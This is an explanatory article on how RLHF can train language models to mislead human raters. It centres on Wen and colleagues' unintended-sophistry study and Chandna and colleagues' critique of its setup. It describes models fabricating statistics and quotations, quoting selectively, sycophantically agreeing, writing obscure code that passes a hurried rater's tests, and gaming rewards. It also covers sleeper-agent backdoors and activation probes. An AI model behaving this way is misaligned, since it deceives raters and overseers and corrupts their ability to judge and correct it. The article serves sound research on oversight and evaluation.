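# AI critiques for human raters, and models that learn to persuade them

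## How ratings train a model, and where raters' mistakes enter

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model to produce answers that people rate highly. Developers use it when nobody can write down a formula for a good answer but people can say which of two answers they prefer. An early version appeared in *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017), which replaced the reward signal that a learning environment normally supplies with a human overseer's choices between short stretches of behaviour. The method has since spread to chatbots, and *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) describes it as a central framework for aligning language models with human preferences.

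RLHF trains a model on the judgements of human raters, which makes it vulnerable to their mistakes. Raters who lack time or expertise sometimes approve wrong answers, and a model can then earn reward by producing the kinds of wrong answers they approve. One proposed remedy is to show raters an AI-written list of the flaws in each answer. Judging that remedy requires knowing where in training the mistakes enter and how much reward a model can gain from them.

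### From comparisons to a trained policy

The usual example is InstructGPT, which OpenAI built from its earlier model GPT-3. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, had them write good answers to a set of prompts, and trained GPT-3 to imitate those answers. This produced a starting version of the policy, the standard name for the model being trained to produce answers.

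Then came the ratings. For each prompt a contractor saw between four and nine sampled answers and ranked them; a ranking of nine answers yields 36 pairwise comparisons. The team trained a second network, the reward model, to predict these comparisons. A reward model takes a prompt and an answer and outputs a single number, r. The link between the numbers and the raters' choices is usually the Bradley-Terry model, in which only the difference between two scores matters:

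P(rater prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

The predicted chance that raters pick A is 50% when the scores are equal and 70% when A's score is about 0.85 higher. Training adjusts the scores until the predictions fit the recorded choices as closely as possible.

The last step needs no people. The policy answers fresh prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and a reinforcement learning algorithm (here proximal policy optimisation, or PPO) makes high-scoring answers more probable. A penalty on the KL divergence, a measure of how far the policy's probabilities have moved from where they started, keeps the changes moderate. Without it, as Liu and colleagues explain, the policy may drift away and exploit weaknesses in the reward model. The penalty limits the damage, but it discourages good changes as much as bad ones.

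Training on ratings can work despite raters' mistakes. On tasks where an answer should contain only information from the input, InstructGPT made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. Direct preference optimisation, a newer method, fits the policy to the comparisons without a separate reward model, so raters' mistakes affect the policy more directly. Where a program can check the answer, as with a mathematical proof in a formal language, developers can reward answers that pass the check and leave raters out, but raters' mistakes remain a problem for tasks that no program can check.

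### Three rewards

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether ordinary RLHF makes wrong answers more convincing. The paper distinguishes three things that are often all called "reward".

- True correctness is what the developers want: the program works, the answer is right. To establish it may take several experts with no time limit, which is too expensive for training at scale.
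- The human rating is the verdict of one person with limited time.
- The training proxy is the automatic score that the policy is optimised against. Usually this is a reward model, though it can be a programmed rule; for coding tasks Wen and colleagues used a rule that imitated their raters' habit of trying only a few simple tests.

A reward model is fitted to predict raters' preferences, so it learns their mistakes too. Suppose two answers are both wrong, and one of them cites an invented statistic. If raters prefer that one 70% of the time, the best-fitting reward model scores it about 0.85 higher. The score accurately predicts raters' preferences, and nothing in the data marks this one as an error. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) classes this problem as a fundamental limit of the method, meaning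 one that no improvement within RLHF can fully remove. It also describes a case in which raters watched flat images of a robotic hand that was supposed to grasp an object. The hand learned to move between the camera and the object, because on a flat image that looked the same as reaching for it.

Mistakes that many raters make in the same direction do more damage than random ones. A rater who clicks carelessly one time in five shrinks the gaps between scores but seldom reverses their order, and more data averages the noise out. InstructGPT's contractors agreed with one another only about 73% of the time, and the training still worked. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) gives length as an example of a shared error. Reward models score longer answers higher even when they are no better, and tired raters may make this worse by falling back on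 the rule that longer is better. Instructions can also skew ratings. When helpfulness conflicted with truthfulness or harmlessness, OpenAI put helpfulness first in InstructGPT's training ratings, but put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation.

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) studies how training on a biased proxy can make a model more likely to agree with a user's false belief. At the optimum of the penalised objective, each answer's new probability is its old probability times e^(βr), rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one, where r is the answer's score under the proxy and β is the strength of optimisation. Any trait, including persuasiveness, therefore becomes more common exactly when answers with the trait have a higher average e^(βr) than answers without it.

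Shapira and colleagues also measured how often reward models favour sycophantic answers. They took factual questions, added a user's mistaken belief to each, generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, and scored them all with publicly available reward models. On roughly 30–40% of the prompts, the agreeing answers had the higher average score. When the researchers then drew many answers per prompt and kept the top-scoring one, sycophancy rose on those prompts and fell on the others. Optimisation therefore amplifies whichever kind of answer the reward model scores higher on average, which on most of these prompts was the correction. Because the researchers planted the false beliefs and told the model which kind of answer to write, the 30–40% figure does not estimate how often reward models favour sycophancy in everyday use.

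### Approval rates and the persuasion advantage

To see what a policy gains from its raters' mistakes, suppose each rating is a yes or a no. The approval rate for correct answers, a_c, is the share of correct answers that raters accept. The false approval rate, a_w, is the share of wrong answers they accept (papers usually call it the false positive rate). The margin is a_c − a_w. It is 100 percentage points for perfect raters and zero for raters who cannot tell right from wrong.

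If the policy answers a share q of questions correctly, its average approval is

q × a_c + (1 − q) × a_w

and each extra percentage point of correctness adds the margin times one point. The margin is, in effect, the price that training pays for being right.

Some wrong answers are plain, with a visible error, while persuasive ones come with a tidy argument, a made-up quotation, or code that passes the obvious tests. The persuasion advantage is the acceptance rate a_w for persuasive wrong answers minus a_w for plain ones. Suppose the policy is right half the time, and raters accept 70% of its correct answers, 40% of its plain wrong answers and 60% of its persuasive wrong answers. The persuasion advantage is then 20 percentage points.

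| What the policy learns | Correct answers | Wrong answers | Average approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 50% | plain | 55% |
| Persuasion only | 50% | persuasive | 65% |
| Correctness only | 83% | plain | 65% |

Persuasion alone raises approval by ten points. To gain the same ten points by being correct more often, the policy must go from 50% correct to 83%. That may not be possible on hard questions, because optimisation reweights answers that the policy already produces. In Shapira and colleagues' formula, the change in a trait scales with p(1 − p), where p is the share of the starting policy's answers that have the trait. If the policy solves a problem once in a thousand attempts, moderate optimisation has very little to amplify. The policy can change how a wrong answer reads without becoming better at solving the problem.

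Making the wrong answers persuasive also shrinks the margin between correct and wrong answers from 30 points to 10, so every later gain in correctness adds only a third as much reward as it did before.

The gain from persuasion is (1 − q) times the persuasion advantage, so it shrinks as the policy answers more questions correctly. Persuasion also raises the training reward only if the proxy reproduces the raters' weakness, and a reward model with little data on persuasive errors might not. A persuasive style far from the starting policy incurs a larger KL penalty. When raters compare answers instead of approving them one at a time, the persuasion advantage corresponds to how strongly they prefer a persuasive wrong answer to a plain one. But if the advantage is positive, the proxy reproduces it, and correctness is hard to raise, then persuasion is the easier way to increase reward, even if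 no one intends the model to persuade.

### Giving the rater a list of flaws

Critique assistance changes only the human rating step of the pipeline. A language model called the critic receives the question and the answer and comments on supposed flaws. The rater reads the answer and these comments before giving a rating. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) ran the first experiment on such help. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, they warned that without careful checking, a model might learn to give answers that look good to the evaluator but are systematically flawed.

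Their proposal assumes that checking a reported flaw is easier than finding one. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) includes an example that makes this plausible. ChatGPT was asked to write a Python function that opens a file only if it lies inside the directory "/safedir". Its solution tested whether the file's path starts with those characters. The critic pointed out that a similarly named directory would get past the test. A rater could easily miss the bug when reading the code, but with the comment, they can quickly see that a file in "/safedir2" would pass. Shah and colleagues make the same case with a legal contract of several thousand pages. Expert lawyers would need a very long time to verify the whole contract, but they could quickly judge a few lines that a critic had picked out.

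Both examples involve a real flaw that sits in one place. McAleese and colleagues acknowledge that a complex bug can spread over many lines and be hard to localise or explain, but they did not investigate such bugs. The assumption looks even weaker when the critique reports a flaw that does not exist. If a comment alleges that a function fails on some unusual input, the rater may have to trace the whole function to discover that it does not, and by then he has done the work that the critique was meant to save. Otherwise, he has to take the critic's word for it. Accepting an assistant's output when it is wrong, and so doing worse than one would have done alone, is called over-reliance. An empty list of flaws also does not show that an answer is correct.

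### Precision and recall of critiques

How much a critic helps a rater depends on what share of its claims are true and what share of the real flaws it reports. *The Critique of Critique* (2024) measures these as precision and recall by splitting a critique into single claims. Precision is the share of the critique's claims that are factually correct. Recall is the share of the points in a reference critique that the critique also covers. Suppose an answer has four flaws and a critic makes five claims. Three claims each identify a different flaw, and two are false, so precision is 60% and recall is 75%. A longer critique with ten claims might identify all four flaws but add six false ones, which raises recall to 100% and lowers precision to 40%.

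McAleese and colleagues found this trade-off in practice. Critiques that made more claims were more likely to catch a given bug, but also more likely to contain something spurious. They could not say which balance is best for RLHF. Precision as defined above also doesn't account for nitpicks, critiques that are true but too minor to matter to the rating, since they count as factual claims like any other.

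A critic with high recall should lower a_w, the approval rate for wrong answers, because it shows raters errors they would have missed. False problems can lower a_c, the approval rate for correct answers, because raters who believe them reject those answers. This risk is greatest when the answer has no flaws, since every flaw the critic reports is then false. Saunders and colleagues' critic had to produce a critique even of a perfect answer, but a separate score indicated whether the answer deserved criticism.

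Ratings can become more accurate without the reward for persuasion shrinking. In the invented example, critiques could cut false approval by 20 points for every kind of wrong answer, from 40% to 20% for plain ones and from 60% to 40% for persuasive ones, while leaving a_c unchanged. For the starting policy, the share of ratings that are right would then rise from 65% to 75%, and a 20-point increase in correctness would raise approval as much as a 33-point increase did before. But the persuasion advantage would still be 20 points, and a policy that made its wrong answers persuasive would still gain ten points of approval. The evidence therefore has to show both whether assistance makes ratings more accurate and whether it shrinks the persuasion advantage.

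## The case that training on human approval teaches models to persuade

The robotic hand that fooled its raters by moving between the camera and the object dates from the first year of modern RLHF. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), which announced the work, reports that the researchers responded by adding thick white lines to the simulated scene so that raters could judge depth.

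That repair depended on the researchers noticing the trick. Paul Christiano, who had worked on the 2017 project, later argued that people would find such tricks harder and harder to notice. His essay *What failure looks like* (2019) contrasts persuading someone with helping them find out what is true. A campaigner who wants Bob to vote for Alice can try many messages on him and repeat the ones that work. Trial and error can't show whether a vote for Alice would help create the society Bob wants, because no quick measurement settles that question. Machine learning searches through huge numbers of strategies, so it widens the gap between goals that are easy to measure and goals that are not. Christiano expected people to cope for a while by improving their measures, as OpenAI did with the white lines, until the systems grew too complex for human reasoning to correct. The essay reports no experiments,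 and Christiano wrote that none of its concerns were new.

Work on sycophancy supplied some of the missing evidence for language models. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, found sycophancy in all five AI assistants they examined, across four kinds of free-form writing task. They then looked for a cause in existing preference data and found that an answer was more likely to be preferred if it matched the user's views. Both people and reward models sometimes preferred a convincingly written sycophantic answer to a correct one. Optimising answers against a reward model sometimes made them less truthful.

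Later work suggests that this pressure is less consistent than it first appeared. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) examines three preference datasets using a grader that takes account of whether the user's claim is valid. The preferred answers were somewhat more validating on average, but ties were common, and the largest margins often occurred where agreement was appropriate. The strength of the preference for agreement also depended on the subject and on how the ratings were collected. This fits Shapira and colleagues' finding that the reward models they tested favoured agreeing answers on a minority of prompts.

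The concern extends beyond sycophancy, which appeals to a belief the user already holds. A persuasive wrong answer can win over a rater who had no opinion on the question.

### Intended and unintended sophistry

Wen and colleagues point out that in most earlier experiments on misleading models, researchers induced the behaviour on purpose, through the prompt, the training data or the reward. They call this intended sophistry. When Sharma and colleagues used human subjects, for instance, they prompted the model to deceive people. Other researchers trained a "sleeper agent", a model that writes subtly vulnerable code whenever a chosen trigger appears in its prompt, or rewarded models with signals designed to be exploited. These experiments show that a model can mislead people, but not whether it will do so when researchers haven't induced it to.

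Failures that nobody had deliberately caused were also well known, but anyone who looked at the results could see that something had gone wrong and reject them. A boat in a racing game earned points by circling and hitting the same target again and again. A model trained to write summaries with a high ROUGE score, which measures word overlap with a reference text, wrote barely readable summaries.

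In unintended sophistry, a model misleads real people even though its developers do nothing to encourage deception. Wen and colleagues expected this to be harder to produce than ordinary exploitation of a reward. During training, the model receives the proxy's score for every answer but no feedback from the people who will judge it afterwards. To mislead them, it has to learn something from the proxy that also works on human readers.

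They set out in advance what unintended sophistry would look like in the data. Human approval would rise more than any gain in correctness could explain, and raters would make more mistakes, in particular by approving more wrong answers.

### Two tasks and three training runs

Wen and colleagues needed tasks whose correct answers they could establish without relying on the raters. For reading, they used QuALITY, a set of questions about passages that average about 5,000 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). Three to five people with no time limit had determined the correct answer to each question. The researchers cut each question's four options to two, the correct one and the wrong one that had attracted the most votes. The policy had to choose an option and write an argument for it.

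The programming experiment used APPS, a collection of hard algorithmic problems. Each problem has a reference solution and, on average, 34 unit tests, which run a program on a fixed input and check the output. The policy had to write a solution in Python, which counted as correct only if it passed every test.

Both starting policies were small models with about 7 billion parameters. The reading policy was Llama-2-7B, which the researchers first trained to imitate 531 answers and arguments from an earlier study of debate. The programming policy was Deepseek-Coder-7B, which they trained on 2,148 reference solutions. They then optimised these policies with PPO against three rewards, two for reading and one for programming.

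One of the reading rewards was a task-specific reward model fitted to 8,525 human judgements of answers and arguments about QuALITY passages. The people making these judgements were told to do their best without a time limit. The other reading reward was general and came from 38,716 comparisons on ChatbotArena, a public website where users submit a prompt, see answers from two models and pick the better one. Developers use this data widely, so the general reward is the closest of the three to common practice.

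For programming, Wen and colleagues had too few human judgements to train a reward model, so they wrote a rule instead. In a pilot study, their raters had tested each program with an average of 2.4 simple cases, avoiding large numbers and long strings. The rule therefore gave a program a reward of 1 if it passed the two simplest APPS tests for the problem, meaning the two that the most programs from the starting policy could pass, and 0 otherwise. This imitated a rater fairly well. The rule's rewards correlated with the raters' verdicts at 0.59, compared with 0.63 between one rater and another. True correctness correlated with the raters' verdicts at only 0.49.

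For the reading task, 35 native English speakers hired through Upwork, a freelancing website, then judged the results. Most of them described themselves as teachers, writers, editors or college students. Ten students of computer science or electronic engineering, all experienced in Python, judged the programs. Wen and colleagues had initially hired 45 people for the reading task and 20 for the programming task, but dismissed those who did badly in a round of practice judgements. These included readers who agreed blindly with the model's arguments and programmers who appeared to be pasting in ChatGPT's verdicts. The remaining raters were probably harder to fool than the original group.

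Readers had three minutes per question, with the passage in front of them. Programmers had ten minutes and could run the program on their own test cases. Everyone rated their confidence that the answer was correct on a five-step scale from 0% to 100%, and anything above 50% counted as approval. Raters earned more money for correct verdicts than for wrong ones. No rater saw the same question twice or knew whether an answer came from the starting policy or the trained one.

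### Approval without correctness

The raters judged answers to 250 questions from each dataset. In all three runs approval rose after training while correctness barely moved.

| Training reward | Change in approval | Raters' error rate, before and after | False approval rate, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
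| Programming | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The error rate is the share of all answers, right or wrong, that the raters misjudged. After the model was trained on the task-specific reward, the raters' error rate was above 50%, which is worse than they would have done by tossing a coin.

Wen and colleagues computed the false approval rates only on questions that both the starting policy and the trained policy got wrong. Otherwise, a trained policy could seem more misleading simply because it had learned to solve the easy questions, leaving only errors that are hard to spot. The restriction is especially useful for the reading task, where each question has just one wrong option, so when both policies are wrong they have picked the same option and only their arguments differ. The two reading runs share a starting policy but start from different rates, 41.0% and 46.7%, because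 each run has its own set of questions that both policies got wrong.

These figures almost directly measure the persuasion advantage, the extra approval that a wrong answer gains by being persuasive. This advantage is 24.1, 23.5 and 18.3 percentage points in the three runs. The comparison is less exact in programming, because two wrong programs for the same problem can differ in their errors as well as in how they look.

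Average approval rose by less than false approval, partly because many of the answers were correct and so couldn't be falsely approved. In the task-specific run, there may be another reason. If about half the answers were wrong, a 24-point increase in false approval would by itself raise average approval by about 12 points, twice the increase the researchers observed. In that case, readers probably approved fewer correct answers than before, which further narrowed the gap between approval of correct and wrong answers.

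Some raters were also more certain of their mistakes. Readers more often marked a wrong answer as correct with 100% confidence. Programmers mostly moved to 75% confidence. Wen and colleagues suspect that people who know how hard these problems are hesitate to call any program free of bugs. They also warn against treating the confidence figures as real probabilities, because the bonus scheme for programmers deliberately discouraged the 50% answer.

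### Other explanations for the raters' mistakes

A few unusually gullible raters could have produced these averages, so Wen and colleagues compared each rater's error rate on the two policies. It was higher on the trained policy for 71% of the raters in the task-specific reading run, 76% in the general one and 90% in the programming run. A paired t-test, which measures how easily chance alone could produce differences this large, gave p-values of 0.003, 0.003 and 0.049. The programming run had ten raters, so it is unsurprising that its result only just passes the usual threshold of 0.05.

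The raters also put in at least as much effort with the trained policy. Readers used their full three minutes with both policies. Programmers spent slightly longer on programs from the trained policy, an average of 558 seconds compared with 540, and wrote slightly more test cases, which were also more varied.

The three-minute time limit was tight. A passage of 5,000 tokens is nearly 4,000 words, which most people would need about a quarter of an hour to read. In three minutes a rater can look up a quotation or skim for a name, but otherwise has to rely on the model's argument. The study therefore measures how well the trained policy persuades people who cannot check most of what it tells them. Many real raters cannot check much either, and Wen and colleagues note that some crowdsourced ratings take about a minute. But they did not test how the result changes with more time or more capable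 raters.

Reinforcement learning might also make wrong answers more convincing no matter what it rewards. To test this, the researchers trained new policies on true correctness, rewarding the reading policy only for choosing the right option and the programming policy only for passing every APPS test. Raters then judged the answers to 160 of the original 250 questions. This time correctness improved, which suggests that the training code worked. Approval rose only slightly or fell, and false approval increased much less than under the proxy rewards.

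For reading, this comparison changes two things at once. The new reward was accurate, but it also ignored the argument completely, so training did not reward the policy for writing well. Raters often found its explanations unconvincing and chose "unsure", which counted as disapproval. One would expect a low rate of false approval from a policy that never learned to argue, whether or not its reward was accurate. The programming comparison is easier to interpret because both rewards come from running tests, and only the set of tests changes, from the two simplest to all of them. With the full set, the raters became more confident and better calibrated, meaning that their confidence matched their accuracy more closely. This is good evidence that the weak tests, rather than optimisation in general, caused the problem in programming.

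### How the arguments changed

Both reading policies invented evidence for wrong answers, but according to Wen and colleagues, training changed how believable that evidence was. The starting policy's evidence was sometimes nonsensical or irrelevant to the answer, and raters noticed.

One question was about the effect of redirecting funds towards open-access journals, which anyone can read without paying. Both policies chose the wrong option, that publishers would end up with more funds. The starting policy defended it with general remarks about subscriptions and publication fees. The trained policy produced what looked like quotations from the passage, full of statistics. In one, two researchers calculated that open access would add $1.7 billion a year to the UK economy and $16 billion to the American one. The rater agreed, explaining that the "statement and statistics indicate that the answer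 is correct". Wen and colleagues describe the statistics as fabricated. Even accurate statistics about national economies would not show that publishers would end up with more funds.

Selective quotation can be harder to catch than fabrication, because a rater who looks for the words will find them in the passage. Another question was whether the Belphins, characters in a science-fiction story, were robots or an alien race. Both policies argued for the wrong answer, aliens, and quoted fragments of the text as support. The rater who saw the starting policy's version objected that the quoted part did not rule out that the Belphins were robots. The rater who saw the trained policy's version thought its selection provided the evidence needed.

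The trained policy also contradicted itself less. The starting policy sometimes defended one option and then drifted into defending the other, so raters could tell that something was wrong even without looking at the passage. Consistency is normally a virtue in an argument, and a reward model has good reason to score it highly, but here it removed a clue that raters had been using.

Some of the remaining errors were hidden in the reasoning. In one argument, the trained policy said that hybrid open-access journals, which let authors pay to make individual articles free to read, follow "green" practices because authors can pay for open access. It then said that fully open-access journals follow "gold" practices for the same reason. The argument read smoothly, and the rater found its logic reasonable even though it used one fact to justify two different labels. The starting policy had called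 hybrid journals a mix of gold and green, and its rater saw at once that this did not support the policy's answer.

### Programs that pass the tests a rater would write

Programs misled raters differently, because raters could run them. Wrong programs from the starting policy typically failed the first test a rater wrote. In the cases Wen and colleagues present, wrong programs from the trained policy passed every test the raters tried, usually three to five. Those tests were not part of the policy's training, but the raters wrote simple tests, and the policy had been rewarded for passing simple tests.

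In one example, both policies attempted the same problem and failed. The starting policy's program reads a list of numbers and a series of queries, and passes each query to a short helper function named "check". Anyone reviewing the program can see that every answer depends on those few lines, so the raters could easily find the mistake there.

The trained policy's program has no helper function. Its logic is spread across nested loops and many if-statements, so a reader has to keep track of many conditions at once. The raters resorted to writing tests, and the program passed them all. But it passed only 26.8% of the full set of APPS tests for the problem, while the starting policy's program passed 58.3%. On a problem with the average 34 tests, that would be about 9 tests compared with 20.

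Both programs are incorrect by the strict standard, since neither passes every test. The program that failed more tests did better with the raters because it failed on inputs they did not think to try. In another pair, however, the trained policy's program also passed 26.8% of the full tests, while the starting policy's passed none. The trained policy's wrong programs were therefore sometimes closer to a solution, and their higher approval was sometimes at least partly deserved.

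Wrong programs in general became harder to read after training. Wen and colleagues found that they had fewer helper functions and higher cyclomatic complexity, which is roughly the number of separate routes through a piece of code. The training rule ran the programs without measuring their readability, so it did not directly reward obscure code and does not obviously explain the change. Either something else about the training favoured obscure code, or it arose as a side effect.

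Raters also took a shortcut by looking for lines likely to break on unusual inputs before working through a program's logic. In one problem, the program had to determine whether a cinema clerk who starts with no money can give change to everyone in a queue. The starting policy's program looked up the two previous customers without checking that they existed, and the rater rejected it for that line. The trained policy's program included such checks. Its rater found no obvious weak point, wrote five tests, all of which the program passed, and approved it even though it was still wrong. Checking for missing customers is good programming practice, just as consistency is good in an argument, but here the checks left the main error in place and removed the sign that would have led the rater to look further.

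The two tasks therefore support somewhat different claims. In the reading task, the trained policy became better at arguing for wrong answers. In the programming task, it became better at passing the checks that a hurried reviewer makes, which earns undeserved approval without any argument. An assistant that points out flaws would have to check quotations and reasoning in the reading task and find inputs that nobody tried in the programming task.

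### A detector that did not carry over

Probes might detect problems that raters cannot see. A probe is a simple classifier that uses a model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing a text, to estimate whether the output is bad. In 2024, MacDiarmid and colleagues built one for sleeper agents. They recorded a model's activations for the question "Are you a helpful AI?", once with the answer yes and once with no, and used the difference between the two as the probe. It identified the sleeper agent's flawed programs with an AUROC of 99.3%. This figure is the chance that a randomly chosen flawed program receives a higher score than a randomly chosen sound one, so guessing would give 50%.

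Wen and colleagues tested a similar probe on their own programming policy. They replaced the simple difference with a small neural network, tried many settings and model layers, and reported the best result, to give the probe the best chance. It still worked on the sleeper agent but did little better than guessing on the policy trained with ordinary RLHF. They concluded that success in detecting planted misbehaviour is a poor guide to success in detecting misbehaviour that arises by itself.

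The probe may have failed because the policy had no hidden knowledge to find. A sleeper agent has a trigger, and its activations may differ sharply depending on whether the trigger is present. A policy that has learned to pass simple tests has no trigger, and it may write wrong programs in exactly the same way as right ones, with nothing inside it that marks them as wrong. This would make the behaviour less sinister but no easier to detect.

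### What Wen and colleagues conclude

The paper appeared at the International Conference on Learning Representations in 2025. Wen and colleagues call unintended sophistry "an unintended but dangerous failure mode of RLHF" and write that it can emerge "even under widely-accepted reward signals". The second phrase fits the ChatbotArena run best, since they invented the programming rule themselves.

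They warn that a policy which has learned to mislead raters will look like a better model, because companies use human ratings to train their models, measure progress and advertise the results. Developers often catch reward problems by reading a few outputs themselves, but that may not work here because the same answers can mislead them too.

Wen and colleagues acknowledge that they studied only two kinds of task and asked raters only to judge whether outputs were right or wrong. They expect the finding to extend to other tasks, reasoning that human weaknesses affect ratings there too, but they did not test this. They also call for experiments on ways to help raters, including critiques. They write that, apart from Saunders and colleagues' study, most work on such help had not tested it on subtle, misleading errors.

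In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) challenge the original paper's training setup and attribute much of the effect it reported to flaws in the code.

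## Whether the persuasion result survives a corrected training setup

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll originally wanted to extend Wen and colleagues' experiment to study feedback from AI models. They first re-ran the published code for the reading task. The policies they trained behaved so oddly that the researchers examined the code closely, and they concluded that the training setup had steered the policies towards persuasion. They published their critique in the 2026 ICLR Blogposts and also published a reply from the original team.

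They agree that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead people, and write that this has already happened in production systems trained on user feedback. But they doubt that this experiment measured the incentive in an ordinary pipeline with paid raters. If faults in the setup left persuasion as the only way to earn reward, the result is closer to intended than to unintended sophistry.

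### A story cut to a tenth, and a reward model without it

During PPO, the code gave the policy only the first 482 of each passage's roughly 5,000 tokens. Some cutting was unavoidable because Llama-2-7B accepts at most 4,096 tokens, but the code's limit was less than an eighth of that.

To estimate how many questions the shortening affected, Chandna and colleagues gave GPT-4o the full story, the shortened one and the question, and asked whether the shortened story still settled the answer unambiguously. Its answer was no for 88.6% of the training questions and 86.4% of the validation questions. GPT-4o could do the underlying task, since it answered 95% and 92% of the questions correctly from the full stories. But a shortened story that fails this strict test may still hint at the right answer.

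If the estimate is right, a policy that got every settled question right and guessed on the rest would be correct on about 56% of the training questions. The starting policy was already correct on about 52%, so reading better could have raised its accuracy by only about four percentage points.

The reward model had even less information, because it received the question, the two options, and the policy's answer and argument, but no part of the story. The task-specific reward model also had no access to the story while it was trained on human judgements. It could learn which kinds of argument tended to accompany correct answers, but it could not check an argument against the text. The general reward model had learned from unrelated ChatbotArena comparisons, but during PPO it too scored arguments without the story.

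The shortened stories kept the policy from finding the right answer, and the reward model would not have scored right answers higher anyway. If a right answer and a wrong one come with equally convincing arguments, a judge that can't see the story has to give them the same score. The share of correct answers, q, was stuck near one half, and the margin between approval of correct and wrong answers was close to zero. The policy could still increase its reward by arguing more convincingly for whichever option it had picked.

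This also makes the invented statistics about open-access journals less surprising. A policy that quotes a text it has mostly not received will often have to make up the quotations, and a reward model without the text cannot distinguish invented quotations from real ones.

### The same letter for nearly every question

The investigation began because the re-run policies gave the same letter about 98% of the time, some choosing A and others B. The problem persisted across several runs and was present before PPO. The starting checkpoint that Wen and colleagues had released already answered B on 88.5% of questions, which they had not known.

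A reward model that cannot recognise the right option will not systematically penalise a policy for always picking the same letter. On two-option questions, such a policy scores about 50% if the right answers are evenly spread. The original policies scored about 52% before PPO and 50% after it. They were therefore close to guessing from the start, rather than showing a reading skill that training failed to improve.

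The policy that the human raters judged may have been less rigid than the re-run ones. In at least one printed example, both policies defend option A, so they did not always answer B.

Despite these faults in the training setup, the measurements still show that raters who had the whole passage approved the trained policy's wrong answers more often. The faults affect the explanation for this, and therefore how far the result should apply to other training runs.

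### Shortened programming problems

The code for the programming task also truncated problem statements and programs to 384 tokens each. Chandna and colleagues found that about 30% of the problem statements were over the limit, so the policy sometimes had to solve a problem whose ending was missing. Any correct program over the limit would lose its last lines and probably fail.

They suggest two ways this could have made the code harder to read. A tight limit favours dense programs, and a policy given only part of the problem may add branches to cover unspecified cases. Either would help explain a change that the training rule did not obviously reward.

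These faults leave more room for honest improvement than those in the reading task. Most problem statements were complete, and the reward came from running the program, so a better program could still get a higher reward. Chandna and colleagues would be "somewhat surprised" if the limits accounted for most of the effect on this task. They ran some small checks but did not retrain the policy.

In Wen and colleagues' control experiment, a policy rewarded for passing every test misled raters far less, which supports the same conclusion. If that run used the same token limits, the limits alone cannot explain why the policy trained on two simple tests misled people. The weakness of those two tests remains the better explanation. The critique therefore weakens the programming result less than the reading results, although the programming result rests on ten raters and a reward that the researchers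 wrote themselves.

### Accuracy rises when the story is restored

Chandna and colleagues then corrected the reading run that used the general reward model. They replaced Llama-2-7B with Llama-3.1-8B, which accepts about 128,000 tokens, and gave the full story to both the policy and the reward model. They also rewrote the prompts so that the policy reasoned before giving its answer, instead of having to answer first and justify it afterwards.

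| | Original setup, re-run | Corrected setup | Corrected setup with the context removed again |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy | Llama-2-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-3.1-8B |
| Story given to the policy | first 482 tokens | complete | heavily shortened |
| Story given to the reward model | none | complete | none |
| Prompts | original | new | new |
| Accuracy after PPO | slightly lower than before | 72%, up from 49% | close to guessing |

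In the corrected run, the proxy reward and the accuracy rose together, whereas in the original run the proxy reward rose but the accuracy did not. This is good evidence that a reward model trained on ordinary human preferences can push a policy towards right answers when both models have the text they need. The corrected run did not include human ratings, so the comparison does not cover them.

Part of the rise could come from the corrected policy learning to finish its answers, or recovering an ability that the underlying model already had. It began at 49%, about the same as guessing, even though it had the full story. Chandna and colleagues attribute this to limited preparatory training. Early in PPO, the policy also often ran out of tokens before giving an answer. Even so, the corrected setup rewarded the improvement, which the original setup had not done.

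### What the corrected run did not measure

The re-examination covers one of the three original training runs and includes no human raters. Each corrected run needed eight A100 processors for about three days, and the researchers had a tight academic budget. They argue that human ratings matter less once the policy no longer exploits the reward model, because a policy must learn to exploit that model before it can learn to mislead people. Wen and colleagues had reasoned similarly.

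A policy can become more accurate while its remaining mistakes become more convincing. The corrected policy was still wrong on 28% of questions, and nobody has measured how often people would approve those answers. Suppose the share of wrong answers that people approve rose from about 47% to 70%, as it did in the original general run. Approved wrong answers would still fall from 24% of all answers to 20%, because there would be fewer wrong answers. Higher accuracy therefore doesn't rule out errors that are harder to catch, and a study of critique assistance would need to look for them.

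When Chandna and colleagues removed the full story again, accuracy fell back to about the level of guessing, but they report that reward hacking was still absent. If the missing context alone had caused the original effect, removing it again should have brought the effect back. The change of model or the change of prompts must also have made a difference, but they did not test these separately. They take the continued absence of reward hacking as a sign that the original result is fragile.

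Their definition of reward hacking makes this run harder to interpret, because it requires accuracy to fall while the proxy reward rises. Unintended sophistry can occur without that fall, for example if a policy stays at 50% accuracy while its arguments become more persuasive. So the run shows that accuracy did not fall, but not that the policy stopped learning to persuade.

Besides changing the order of reasoning and answering, the new prompts add a description of a system that checks every quotation against the story and marks it as verified or unverified. They tell the reward model not to trust unverified quotations and warn the policy that it will lose points for them. This would discourage one of the main tricks the original policy used. It is a sensible feature for a training pipeline, but it goes beyond repairing a fault, and it may explain why restoring the old cuts did not restore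 the old behaviour.

No one appears to have published a replication that keeps the old prompts and a single model, changes only how much of the story the policy and the reward model receive, and has people judge the results.

### Wen's reply

The original team gives three defenses of the setup, one of which is that popular training software, including the trlx library they used, commonly shortens inputs. They concede that leading laboratories may have enough computing power to train on long texts, but say many other companies may not.

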